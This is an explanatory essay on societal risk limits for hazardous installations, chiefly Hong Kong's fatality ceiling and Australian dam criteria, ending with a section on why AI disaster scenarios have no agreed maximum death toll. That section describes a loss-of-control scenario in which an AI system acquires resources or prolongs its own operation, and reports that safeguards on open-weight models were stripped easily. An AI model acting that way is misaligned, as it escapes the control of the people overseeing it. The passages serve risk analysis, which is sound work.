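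A very small estimate also has this problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind this estimate is far larger than that.

When a calculated risk is already close to zero, nearly any correction raises it, because it can hardly go lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. The same asymmetry explains why the problem is concentrated at the bottom of the diagram. For a higher calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, flaws that add 1 in 10 million raise the total by only 1%.

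### Physical bounds and independent arguments

The best replies try to shrink the second half of the formula, for example by finding a fact that limits the danger even if the analysis is wrong. Physicists point out that cosmic rays, often at higher energies than any collider can reach, have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. For a chlorine store, the comparable fact is the quantity in the tank. If the store holds too little gas to kill 1,000 people in any weather, a mistake about valves or welds cannot raise the death toll past the ceiling. The owner then complies by limiting the possible death toll and never has to prove a frequency of one in a billion.

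An accident record can also provide a bound, though a weaker one. Suppose the record for similar tanks shows that they fail less than once in 100,000 years, even if the design study is flawed. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the contribution falls to 10⁻⁸, which is still ten times the floor.

Another way is to add a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the accident would then have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the contribution is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the one-in-a-billion floor. Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole study by Steven Giddings and Mangano for taking this approach. Giddings and Mangano argue that such black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would probably keep their electric charge, and that if stable, neutral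 ones could endanger the Earth, they would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

It is hard to make two arguments in a hazard assessment independent, because the two teams often use the same failure database and the same gas-cloud model. If one flaw in ten is common to both arguments, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, and the contribution rises back to 10⁻⁸.

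Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) connects the worry with "Pascal's mugging", the problem of how to treat a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism for a pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. That answer does not apply to a chlorine store, where the mechanism is well known. It also relies on comparing the harm from acting with the harm from not acting, which a ceiling does not involve, so a ceiling needs the floor to exclude cases like the pencil.

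Ord and colleagues argue that even if there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported probabilities at face value, a reported probability of one in a billion would still rise to about one in 10 million.

A regulator could accept all this and keep the floor as a convention. Every assessor would follow the same procedure and stop at 10⁻⁹, without claiming that this is how often the disaster would really happen. This would work for comparing sites, but it is a poor basis for telling residents that an accident is "non-credible", and it leaves an incentive to refine the calculation until the result falls below the floor. If officials instead added a realistic allowance for error, few sites where an accident could reach more than 1,000 people could ever qualify by frequency, and the ceiling would be nearly absolute.

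### Australian dams and the line that levels off

Australian dam engineers faced the same limit on what anyone can demonstrate and responded by relaxing the criterion. A working group of the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD, 1998) proposed horizontally truncating criterion lines that have a slope of −1. The upper line, the limit of tolerability, levels off at 1 in a million per year. The lower line, an objective for new dams and major enlargements, levels off at 1 in 10 million per year.

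This reversed the committee's approach of four years earlier. ANCOLD recounts that the 1994 guidelines used lines that grew steeper as the death toll rose, which the committee had adapted from a proposal for the nuclear industry. Its members thought these lines came closer to community values, because governments and companies spend heavily to prevent a repeat of accidents that kill many people, such as the Granville rail disaster.

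The working group changed its position because it doubted that engineers could achieve lower failure probabilities at a practicable cost, given how uncertain they are about materials and the ground under a dam. It thought that, at the least, they could not assess such low probabilities reliably. Historically, about 1 in 10,000 dams has failed each year, so meeting the limit already requires a hundredfold improvement on the record, and meeting the objective a thousandfold. ANCOLD also compares the limit with traditional design. An earth dam built to withstand the largest flood that engineers consider possible, with no spare height above the water, has a yearly failure probability of a little less than 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Many dams that met the accepted standard would have exceeded a much lower limit, and upgrading them all would probably have been unrealistically expensive.

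The drawback of levelling off is that very different disasters get the same limit. If a line permits one death once in 10,000 years and has a slope of −1, it reaches once in a million years at 100 deaths. If it levels off there, a dam that could drown 10,000 people has the same limit as one that could drown 100, although the expected deaths at that limit are a hundred times higher. The proposal softens this with two measures, neither of which sets a maximum death toll. Owners of dams between the two lines must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the affected public must be consulted wherever a risk-based decision involves expected fatalities.

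The engineers' doubts don't settle what an authority should tolerate, either. If nobody can show that a dam above a city is safe enough, one possible conclusion is that nobody should build it. That conclusion is more persuasive for a new dam. It is hard to apply to an existing dam, whose owner can't meet a limit that no engineer knows how to meet.

ANCOLD revised its guidelines in 2003 and again in 2022. AECOM's *Grahamstown Dam Risk Assessment Summary Report* describes an assessment that the engineers finished in mid-2024 under the 2022 edition. The 1998 figures explain why the committee levelled the line off, but they are not a guide to the current limits. ANCOLD leaves regulators to decide whether a risk is tolerable.

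Hong Kong's rule also contains a flat line, although the official diagram doesn't show it. For any accident with more than 1,000 deaths, the tolerated frequency is 1 in a billion per year, so the limit is the same for 10,000 deaths as for 1,001. This line differs from the one in the 1998 dam proposal mostly in being lower. An accident that would kill 5,000 people once in two million years is within the dam proposal's limit, subject to further reduction, but is 500 times as frequent as Hong Kong's rule tolerates.

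## What a vertical limit implies about trade-offs between risks

A planner usually has to choose between hazards. A city that needs clean water, for example, also needs some way to disinfect it. A ceiling at 1,000 deaths sometimes favours the option that would kill more people on average.

### One tank or fifty drums

Suppose a waterworks can keep its chlorine in one large tank or in fifty drums. The tank would rupture once in 10 million years and kill 1,500 people. Each drum would burst once in a million years and kill 10 people, so the fifty would cause an accident once in 20,000 years. If which 10 of the 500 nearest residents a burst drum kills depends on the wind, each resident has a yearly risk of 1 in a million from the drums, well within Hong Kong's individual limit. The table compares the two options over 10 million years.

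| Over 10 million years | One tank | Fifty drums |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per accident | 1,500 | 10 |
| Accidents | 1 | 500 |
| Total deaths | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Accidents allowed by Hong Kong's upper line without the ceiling | 6.7 | 1,000 |
| Accidents allowed with the ceiling | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Accidents allowed by the Dutch line | 0.004 | 100 |

Without the ceiling, Hong Kong would tolerate either option, subject to further risk reduction. With the ceiling, the tank's accident frequency is a hundred times the limit, so only the drums are tolerable, although they would kill more than three times as many people. Neither option would be acceptable under the Dutch line.

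A planner who chooses the drums for the sake of safety has to count each death in the large accident as at least 3.3 times as bad as a death in a small one. This is not an extreme position. According to *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), most proposals for measuring the social cost of an accident with N deaths make it a function of N^α, and a common view sets α above 1, which makes one large accident worse than many small ones that kill the same number in total. An α of about 1.24 is enough to make the tank the worse option, so the ranking of tank and drums doesn't show that the ceiling is unreasonable.

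The drums are in the ALARP region, but a cost-benefit analysis might not justify making them as safe on average as the tank, which would be worth about £350 a year at the British figure of £1 million per death. The Hong Kong Civil Engineering and Development Department (2025) notes that cost and benefit alone cannot settle such matters, because the community's needs and preferences may also count.

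In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object to criterion lines with or without a ceiling.

### The step at 1,000 deaths

The thousandfold drop in the tolerated frequency at 1,000 deaths is harder to defend than a preference for small accidents. If the tolerated frequency reflects how bad an accident is, the 1,001st death makes the accident a thousand times worse, and so adds 999 times as much harm as the first thousand deaths together. Nobody believes that any particular person's death does this. A defender of the ceiling has to justify the drop either by what happens to a city after a disaster or by how people behave under a rule.

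The step also limits what the diagram can tell a planner about average harm. The expected deaths per year equal the sum of F(N) over every whole number N. An installation whose F-N curve followed the upper line all the way to 1,000 deaths would therefore have expected deaths of

0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0075 per year,

or one death every 134 years. Hong Kong could tolerate this installation. It could not tolerate one whose only possible accident would kill 1,001 people slightly more often than once in a billion years, although that accident adds only about one death per million years. The tolerable site would kill about 7,500 times as many people on average.

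### Ways to get under the limit

An operator just above the ceiling has a strong reason to change something. Whether the change protects anyone depends on the details.

The operator could split the tank into two half-size tanks at separate sites. If each ruptured once in 10 million years and killed 750 people, expected deaths would stay the same, because accidents would be half as large and twice as common. Yet the pair would now pass, even if both tanks were plotted on a single diagram, since the upper line allows about 13 accidents with 750 deaths in 10 million years and the two tanks would cause two. If half the chlorine could still kill 900 people, splitting the tank would raise expected deaths by a fifth, and the pair would still pass.

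Splitting helps when the second site has few neighbours. If an accident there would kill 50 people, expected deaths fall by almost half. The tanks also need distance or a barrier between them, so that one rupture does not cause another. If they stood side by side, a first rupture in either tank would occur twice in 10 million years. If 1 in 100 of those ruptures spread to the other tank, the frequency of the full disaster would be 2 in a billion per year, twice the floor. The operator would have to show that fewer than 1 in 200 ruptures spread. The caverns and blast walls at Hong Kong's explosives depot are meant to prevent this kind of spread.

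Splitting a store can also change which officials review it. In Hong Kong, a 40-tonne store of liquefied petroleum gas counts as a potentially hazardous installation, while two 20-tonne stores on separate sites fall below the threshold. Hung and Lee note, however, that an assessment under the environmental ordinance must take account of other existing, committed and planned projects, so the risk from one store can still count in the assessment of its neighbour. Smaller stores may also need more deliveries, which moves part of the hazard onto the roads.

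Planners can reduce the toll by moving people instead. Suppose a gas cloud would reach 2,200 residents and kill 1,100 of them. Planners rehouse 300 residents just beyond the range at which the model predicts deaths, and the calculated toll falls to 950. But the gas could still kill people in the new homes. If their chance of dying there were really 40%, the toll would be 1,070. The move would save 30 lives in the accident instead of 150, and the store would still be over the limit.

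Where the line falls also depends on the consequence model. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports major differences between these models, so analysts can calculate different levels of risk for the same plant. In response, the Dutch authorities standardised the method because they considered comparable results more important than results that are correct in absolute terms. Standardising prevents an operator from choosing a model for its favourable results, but it does not make the calculated edge of the hazard range more accurate.

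Moving people a long way, or to the sheltered side of a hill, protects them much better, but it could still add more risk than it removes. A tank that ruptures once in 10 million years exposes each resident to a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10 million. The average risk of dying in traffic is about 1 in 10,000 per year. If a longer journey to work raised that by just 1%, the resident would take on at least ten times the risk that the move removed. Some of the measures the Hong Kong Planning Department lists avoid this problem because residents stay where they are. Operators can move the part of a site from which gas could escape, and the authorities can alter existing housing blocks or build protective bunds.

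Replacing the tank with drums removes the risk of one large accident but accepts more frequent small ones. The drums would save lives on average only if each burst less than once in 3.3 million years, instead of once in a million years. The comparison also omits the staff who have to connect and change the fifty drums, because Hong Kong's guidelines cover only people outside the fence. Generating chlorine on site is a better trade-off because it leaves no drums to burst.

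Far above the ceiling, the incentive to reduce the death toll is weak. If an old depot could kill 5,000 people once in 100 million years, halving the toll would save 2,500 lives in the accident, but the depot would still breach the limit by the same factor of ten. Officials might well insist on the change anyway, but on the diagram, a lower toll does not reduce the breach until it reaches 1,000.

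### Reasons for a sharp limit

One defence of the ceiling is that a disaster too large for a city's hospitals and rescue services differs in kind from a smaller one. Doctors who could save most of 200 poisoned patients might save few of 5,000. This is a good reason to worry about large accidents, but it is easy to count twice, because a careful assessor has already included the extra deaths from full hospitals in N. N still leaves out the harm to everyone else, such as patients with other illnesses who cannot get treatment, or residents of a district that loses its schools and employers.

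The 1980 paper *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* accounts for such harm by modelling the direct, personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society and then combining the two. A city could argue that the indirect impact rises steeply once the emergency services fail. Because services usually become overloaded gradually, and the number of injured people matters as much as the number of dead, this argument supports a line that bends downwards over some range of death tolls. It supports a vertical drop at 1,000 deaths only if the city can show that a particular failure occurs at that toll. Hong Kong's planning guidelines give no such reason for the number.

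A stronger argument for the ceiling is that estimates of very low frequencies are unreliable. Suppose the tank would really rupture once in 500,000 years, but an optimistic consultant estimates once in 5 million. Under the sloping line, this tenfold error turns a failure into a pass. Under the ceiling, the consultant would have to understate the frequency by a factor of 2,000 for the tank to pass. Officials can also check the quantity of chlorine and the number of nearby flats much more easily than a failure rate.

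Allowing for errors in the assessment can reverse the comparison between the tank and the drums. Suppose the tank's assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, and a tank with a flawed assessment ruptures once in 10,000 years. The overall frequency then rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1.1 in a million per year. Expected deaths from the tank become 0.00165 per year, more than three times those from the drums, and the tank fails on the sloping line as well. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 1,000, the tank would still be safer on average. The estimate for the drums is easier to test, because an industry using 100,000 similar drums should see about one such burst every ten years, and a much higher rate would soon show up in its records.

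This defence works best when the predicted toll is far above the ceiling. An operator whose worst accident is predicted to kill 5,000 people cannot get below a ceiling of 1,000 by changing an assumption about the weather. If the prediction is 1,050, however, a 5% reduction is enough, and models may differ by more than that. Under a ceiling, operators gain less from optimistic estimates of frequency and more from optimistic estimates of deaths.

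Public trust is a weaker basis for a ceiling. People may lose confidence in a whole industry after one terrible accident, but that loss need not be proportional to the number of deaths. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* draws on several empirical studies to argue that no function of the number of deaths adequately models an accident's impact on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of what may happen later. If so, a small accident in a poorly understood plant could damage trust more than a larger one with a familiar cause. This gives regulators a reason to look beyond expected deaths, but it also counts against a limit that depends only on whether the toll exceeds 1,000.

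### Two acceptable risks, one unacceptable pair

Some philosophers object more generally to absolute limits under risk. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider theories that forbid certain acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Their example is a skier who is about to kill several people, perhaps deliberately. A rescuer can stop the skier only by shooting. If killing an innocent skier is absolutely wrong, how sure of the skier's guilt must the rescuer be?

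*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out three possible answers. The prohibition could apply whenever there is any chance of innocence, but almost every act carries some chance of almost any wrong, so this would forbid nearly everything. It could apply only when innocence is certain, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could apply above a threshold, so that large benefits can justify a risk below the threshold but nothing can justify one above it. A fatality ceiling with a frequency floor has this third structure, with the floor as the threshold.

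Jackson and Smith, and Huemer after them, argue that a threshold leads to paradox. Suppose the rescuer may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 10%. Two skiers on different slopes each threaten a separate group, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Similarly, suppose accidents with more than 1,000 deaths have a frequency of 0.6 in a billion per year at each of two chlorine stores. Each store passes as a separate project, but if one applicant proposes both as a single project, it fails because the total is 1.2 in a billion.

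Two acts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In Huemer's example, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. He excludes such cases by requiring that each act be permissible whether or not the agent performs the other. The two stores meet this condition if neither can damage the other and a regulator judges each separately. The verdict then changes only because somebody has grouped them.

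One reply is to deny that the acts are morally independent and apply the threshold to the whole series. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society. Suppose the threshold is 10% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that. A million convictions could still include about 100 innocent people, and the chance of convicting at least one would be far above the threshold. If each juror counted only the risks from their own past verdicts, two jurors hearing the same case could need different standards of proof.

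A regulator is better placed than a juror because one office can track every permit. Hong Kong already adds up the rare accidents within a single assessment. It could extend this to the whole city, much as the Dutch committee on flood defences derived a limit for each site from a national allowance. But if fifty sites shared a limit of 1 in a billion per year, each would get 1 in 50 billion, and that share would shrink whenever the city approved another site. Since nobody can use accident records to show that a site meets even the present floor, a citywide limit of this size would in practice forbid any site that could kill more than 1,000 people.

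Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. The rescuer has to justify the risk to each skier separately. If neither skier's chance of being innocent exceeds the threshold, the decision to shoot both wrongs nobody, and the combined figure of 15% has no moral weight of its own.

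Huemer argues that a version of this view has absurd implications in war. If the threshold is 10%, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Yet he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

For hazardous installations, the individualist reply supports a limit on individual risk but cannot support a consequence ceiling, which limits the total number of deaths in one accident. The tank exposes each resident to at most a hundredth of Hong Kong's individual risk limit, so no resident has grounds to complain about their own risk, yet the ceiling still rules out the tank. Huemer's example of the ten cities helps to explain why a regulator might also want some limit on total deaths. Another familiar reply is that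 absolute prohibitions apply only to intended harm, which would exclude accidents at a gas store.

Huemer's solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If causing a disaster with certainty has weight W, then a probability p of causing it has weight p × W. A planner could give a 1,500-death accident the weight of 10,000 separate deaths and would then choose the drums over the tank. The weights of two independent projects add up, so the paradox does not arise. The planner would have to choose W openly and accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh the disaster.

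Hong Kong's guideline is less absolute than the diagram suggests. The introduction to the Hong Kong Planning Department's *Hong Kong Planning Standards and Guidelines* says that officials should apply the standards with some flexibility, since they affect scarce land and money, and that trade-offs may be necessary for the good of the community. If a senior official may approve a store that breaches the ceiling, the ceiling is a strong presumption, and Jackson and Smith's argument does not refute it, though it gives the official a reason to ask how many similar projects the city has already approved. Where officials apply the limit rigidly, as engineers reported in 1999, they still face the paradox in practice, even though the manual allows flexibility.

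Flexibility has a drawback, though, because the ceiling is a safeguard against optimistic frequency estimates only while applicants expect officials to enforce it. If an operator can win an exception by presenting a very low frequency and a large public benefit, officials must again decide whether to believe the frequency. They can reduce this problem by granting exceptions only for reasons that do not depend on the estimate, such as the lack of any other site for an essential city service.

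## Why AI scenarios have no agreed maximum death toll

A ceiling on deaths works only if somebody can calculate the worst accident a site could have. For a chlorine store, assessors need to know how many tonnes the largest tank holds, what the weather could be, and how many people are downwind. The gas thins as it mixes with air, so even in the worst weather on record it kills only within a limited area. Suppose that area is 0.08 square kilometres, with 27,500 people per square kilometre. The worst case is then 0.08 × 27,500 = 2,200 deaths. No plausible error in the model would make one tank of chlorine a threat to another country.

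In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to general-purpose AI. They write that a rocket may fail catastrophically, but its effects stay within well-understood limits. An advanced AI system could fail in ways that change the setting in which it operates, and they see no clear bound on the harm that might follow.

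### What replaces tonnes, weather and neighbours

The nearest equivalent to the quantity in the tank is capability, meaning what a model can do or help a person do. A tank's gauge gives an upper limit on what can escape, but a capability test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. A model that fails to solve a dangerous problem in testing might still solve it with a better prompt or an extra tool. Wisakanto and colleagues expect testers to miss part of a system's ability more often than not. A developer or user can also add abilities after the test by training the model further.

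Estimating how many people an AI system could kill requires knowing which accounts, software, laboratories and machines the system or its user can reach, just as estimating deaths from a gas release requires knowing the weather, which determines where the cloud goes. Assessors can use decades of wind records to choose which weather to consider. Access is harder to predict, because customers connect models to new tools after release and other firms build them into products the developer has never seen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no standard way to list these dependencies.

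Developers have the least control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several of these models and found them comparable in capability to the most advanced models. The team could also remove their safeguards easily and at low cost.

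The number of people downwind is the hardest input to find an equivalent for in an AI scenario. A chlorine cloud gets weaker as it spreads, but software can be copied to as many computers as can run it, and a contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects. The initial amount therefore doesn't limit the number of deaths. The only firm limit is the world's population of about 8 billion, which is the same for every AI model and so can't help a regulator distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

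For weaker systems, an assessor can sometimes rule out a scenario by showing that the model lacks an ability the scenario requires. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors use such arguments to lower a scenario's estimated likelihood. But these arguments become harder to make as models improve, and if the assessor is wrong, the scenario would still kill just as many people.

A limit on deaths could also come from outside the model. RAND proposes restricting dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early and responding quickly to an attack. Early detection and a fast response might keep an outbreak small. But governments, DNA suppliers and hospitals would have to provide most of these defences, so a regulator could not work out the maximum toll by examining the AI system alone. A Hong Kong planner is in a better position because the same authorities can restrict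 both the tank and the housing beside it.

### Two routes to mass death

In the pandemic scenario, a person uses AI to help make and release a pathogen. Guerra divides the attack into broad stages, which are obtaining materials, designing, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon, and releasing it. Getting information from a model is one small step in this process, and the attacker faces technical, practical and motivational barriers throughout.

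Disease can kill on this scale without AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed between five and eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who fears that many malicious but otherwise average people would have "an easy way to kill millions of people". He adds that people who already have the expertise might cause more destruction than before.

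These two claims imply different changes to an F-N curve. If more people could start an outbreak, outbreaks of a given size would be more frequent and the curve would rise, but the maximum toll would stay the same. If experts could make a worse pathogen, the curve would extend to the right, to a higher maximum toll. Transformer cautions that such warnings rest on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled attack of this kind has happened.

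In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues an objective in a harmful way and people cannot stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the system would not need to be conscious or hostile. A capable system might acquire resources or prolong its own operation simply because either could help it complete almost any task. The danger depends on a combination of conditions, including capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and weak safeguards.

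Some AI scenarios end in human extinction, while others end in an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence while remaining alive and even prosperous. An F-N curve would not show this loss because it measures harm only in deaths.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability for any of these outcomes, and they insist that showing AI could cause serious harm does not show it could cause extinction. People live in many different places and conditions, and some could adapt after an extreme disaster. Anyone who claims that a system could kill everybody must explain why nobody would intervene in time and why no group would survive. The lack of an accepted upper limit on deaths is therefore a gap in knowledge, not evidence that the true figure is in the billions.

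There is little experience to fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. For a scenario that combines both routes, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own.

### A severity scale that ends at "500 million or more"

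Wisakanto and colleagues do not try to calculate a worst case. They ask assessors to place each scenario in one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a matrix converts the pair into a score from 0 to 9. The table gives the scores for three of the likelihood levels.

| Severity level | Deaths, from | One of their examples | Score at 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Score at 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Score at 1 in a trillion or less |
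|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal | 1 | Multi-car crash | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, tragic | 20 | Plane crash | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | Iraq War | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | Second World War | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | Third world war | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The boundaries come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 and multiply by the next number in the sequence to reach each new boundary:

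21
21 × 34 = 714
714 × 55 = 39,270
39,270 × 89 ≈ 3.5 million
3.5 million × 144 ≈ 500 million

After rounding, these are the upper ends of the first five levels. The next factor, 233, would end the sixth level at about 117 billion deaths, many times the world's population, so in practice the top level is open-ended. The levels widen because harm from AI may grow as it spreads through society, and Wisakanto and colleagues chose the starting point so that the levels would be a practical size. The 500 million figure therefore comes from how they spaced the levels, not from a model of an AI disaster.

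Hong Kong's 1,000-death limit falls near the bottom of the third level. If an assessor reports only that a scenario is "severe", a regulator cannot tell whether it would kill 800 people, which can be tolerable under Hong Kong's criteria, or 30,000, which cannot. Every scenario in the top three levels would far exceed the limit.

The matrix itself sets no maximum death toll. A scenario in the top level scores 6 even at odds of 1 in 100 million, the same as a third-level scenario at odds of 1 in 100. At the lower ends of those bands, the expected deaths are 500 million ÷ 100 million = 5 and 700 ÷ 100 = 7, so here the matrix treats the two much as a risk-neutral line would. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to others to decide which scores are acceptable.

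The likelihood levels leave a gap between 1 in 100 million, where the second-lowest level ends, and 1 in a trillion, where the lowest begins. Hong Kong's floor falls in this gap. An assessor who thinks the chance of 500 million deaths is 1 in a billion must either round up and record a score of 6 or round down and record a zero. Under the instructions, a team whose members disagree should favour the highest well-justified estimate, which suggests a score of 6.

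The method also reports only the highest score, whereas an F-N curve adds frequencies together. Suppose assessors find ten separate ways in which a system could cause 500 million deaths, each with odds of 1 in 50,000. Each scores 7, so the summary shows a 7. Their combined odds are about 1 in 5,000, which would score 8. The workbook that applies the method was an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. The method's levels have one advantage over a plain death count, which is that they also cover economic collapse and the breakdown of social order.

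### Evidence from the laboratory

Researchers can test some of the early steps towards a pandemic. The largest public trial of this kind is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks that model building a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

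The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

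Other measures were more favourable to the LLMs. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher success rate at nearly every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling.

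Computer-based tests show larger gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with a 2026 study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on digital tasks as novices with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices evidently failed to use much of the models' ability.

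This help may have done little for the novices' laboratory work because the work needs practical skill that text can't supply, or because the advice was bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect answers, while 2026 models gave more accurate ones. This partly supports the bad-advice explanation, but it doesn't prove that more novices would have finished with the newer models. The trial's result will soon be outdated if bad advice was the main obstacle, but it may hold for longer if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

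Developers have acted without settling this question. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a judgement about what the models can do, with no estimate of yearly frequency or number of deaths.

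The laboratory trial doesn't supply them either. It stops well before the release of a pathogen, and Guerra says the risk of the whole route is very hard to test. Even if LLMs doubled the success rate in the laboratory, completed attacks would become twice as frequent only if every other stage stayed the same. A regulator would also need to know how frequent they were before. The size of an outbreak would depend on the pathogen and the public response, which the trial did not examine. The evidence makes the early part of the route more credible than it was a few years ago, but it isn't enough to plot a point on an F-N diagram.

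### One installation, one model or a whole industry

Hong Kong applies its limit to one installation for one year, but other industries use other units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites British nuclear limits per plant-year and the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A limit that suits one technology can be far too lenient for another. If people used an AI system for a billion hours a year, and each hour carried a 1 in a billion chance of a disaster, they should expect about one disaster a year. The aviation rule is tolerable partly because one failed aircraft can kill only a limited number of people.

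For AI, the unit could be a model, a developer or all developers together. Even "a model" is unclear. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors choose anything from a single build to a product series, including future versions.

A limit on each AI model would leave the industry's total risk uncapped, just as Hong Kong's limit on each site leaves the city's total uncapped. This is less serious for chlorine stores, because a family living beside one store is usually out of reach of the others. A pandemic caused by any model could reach everyone, so everyone would be exposed to the combined risk from all models.

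It may also be impossible to assign an attack to one model. An attacker could use one company's model to plan and another's to fix mistakes. Developers often avoid the problem by estimating marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can then build up without anyone noticing. If each release raised the frequency of a disaster by 10% over the previous one, each increase might look small, but after ten releases the frequency would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰).

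### From a single release to a yearly frequency

A chlorine store creates risk for as long as it operates, so a yearly frequency describes that risk well. Releasing an AI model may instead be a one-time decision with a single probability of going wrong. To compare the two, an assessor has to spread that probability over a period of years.

Let p be the probability that a release leads to a disaster within T years, and assume that the danger is the same throughout. The yearly frequency f then follows from

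p = 1 − e^(−fT), so f = −ln(1 − p)/T.

For small probabilities, this is close to p/T, so a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years becomes about 1 in 10,000 per year. For large probabilities, p/T is too low. It gives 5% per year for a 50% chance over ten years, when the correct frequency is 6.9%.

The answer depends heavily on T. Spread over a century, the same 1 in 1,000 chance falls to 1 in 100,000 per year, although the release is no safer. To reach Hong Kong's floor of 1 in a billion, the assessor would have to spread it over a million years. An authority that accepted converted figures would need to fix T itself, or developers could choose a long period to report a low frequency.

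The scores in Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix have a similar problem because they depend on the likelihood over an assessment period, which might be one year or five. Suppose a system has a 3 in a million chance each year of causing a disaster in the fifth severity level. It scores 5 over one year but 6 over five years, because its chance rises to 15 in a million, which falls in the next likelihood level.

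The conversion also obscures when the danger occurs. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause a disaster within a year, and believes the model is otherwise harmless. The frequency is then 1 in 1,000 in the first year and zero afterwards. Averaged over ten years, it becomes 1 in 10,000 a year, which is ten times too low for the first year and too high for the other nine. If the first year passed without a disaster, the developer could conclude that the flaw was absent, whereas a chlorine tank that survives its first year can still rupture in its second.

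Stating a risk as a yearly probability also suggests that someone can reconsider each year whether to accept it. Hong Kong can empty a tank if new flats go up beside it, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw the model, at least while people still control it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so it accepts the risk for every later year when it releases the model. That decision should be judged by the total probability over all those years.

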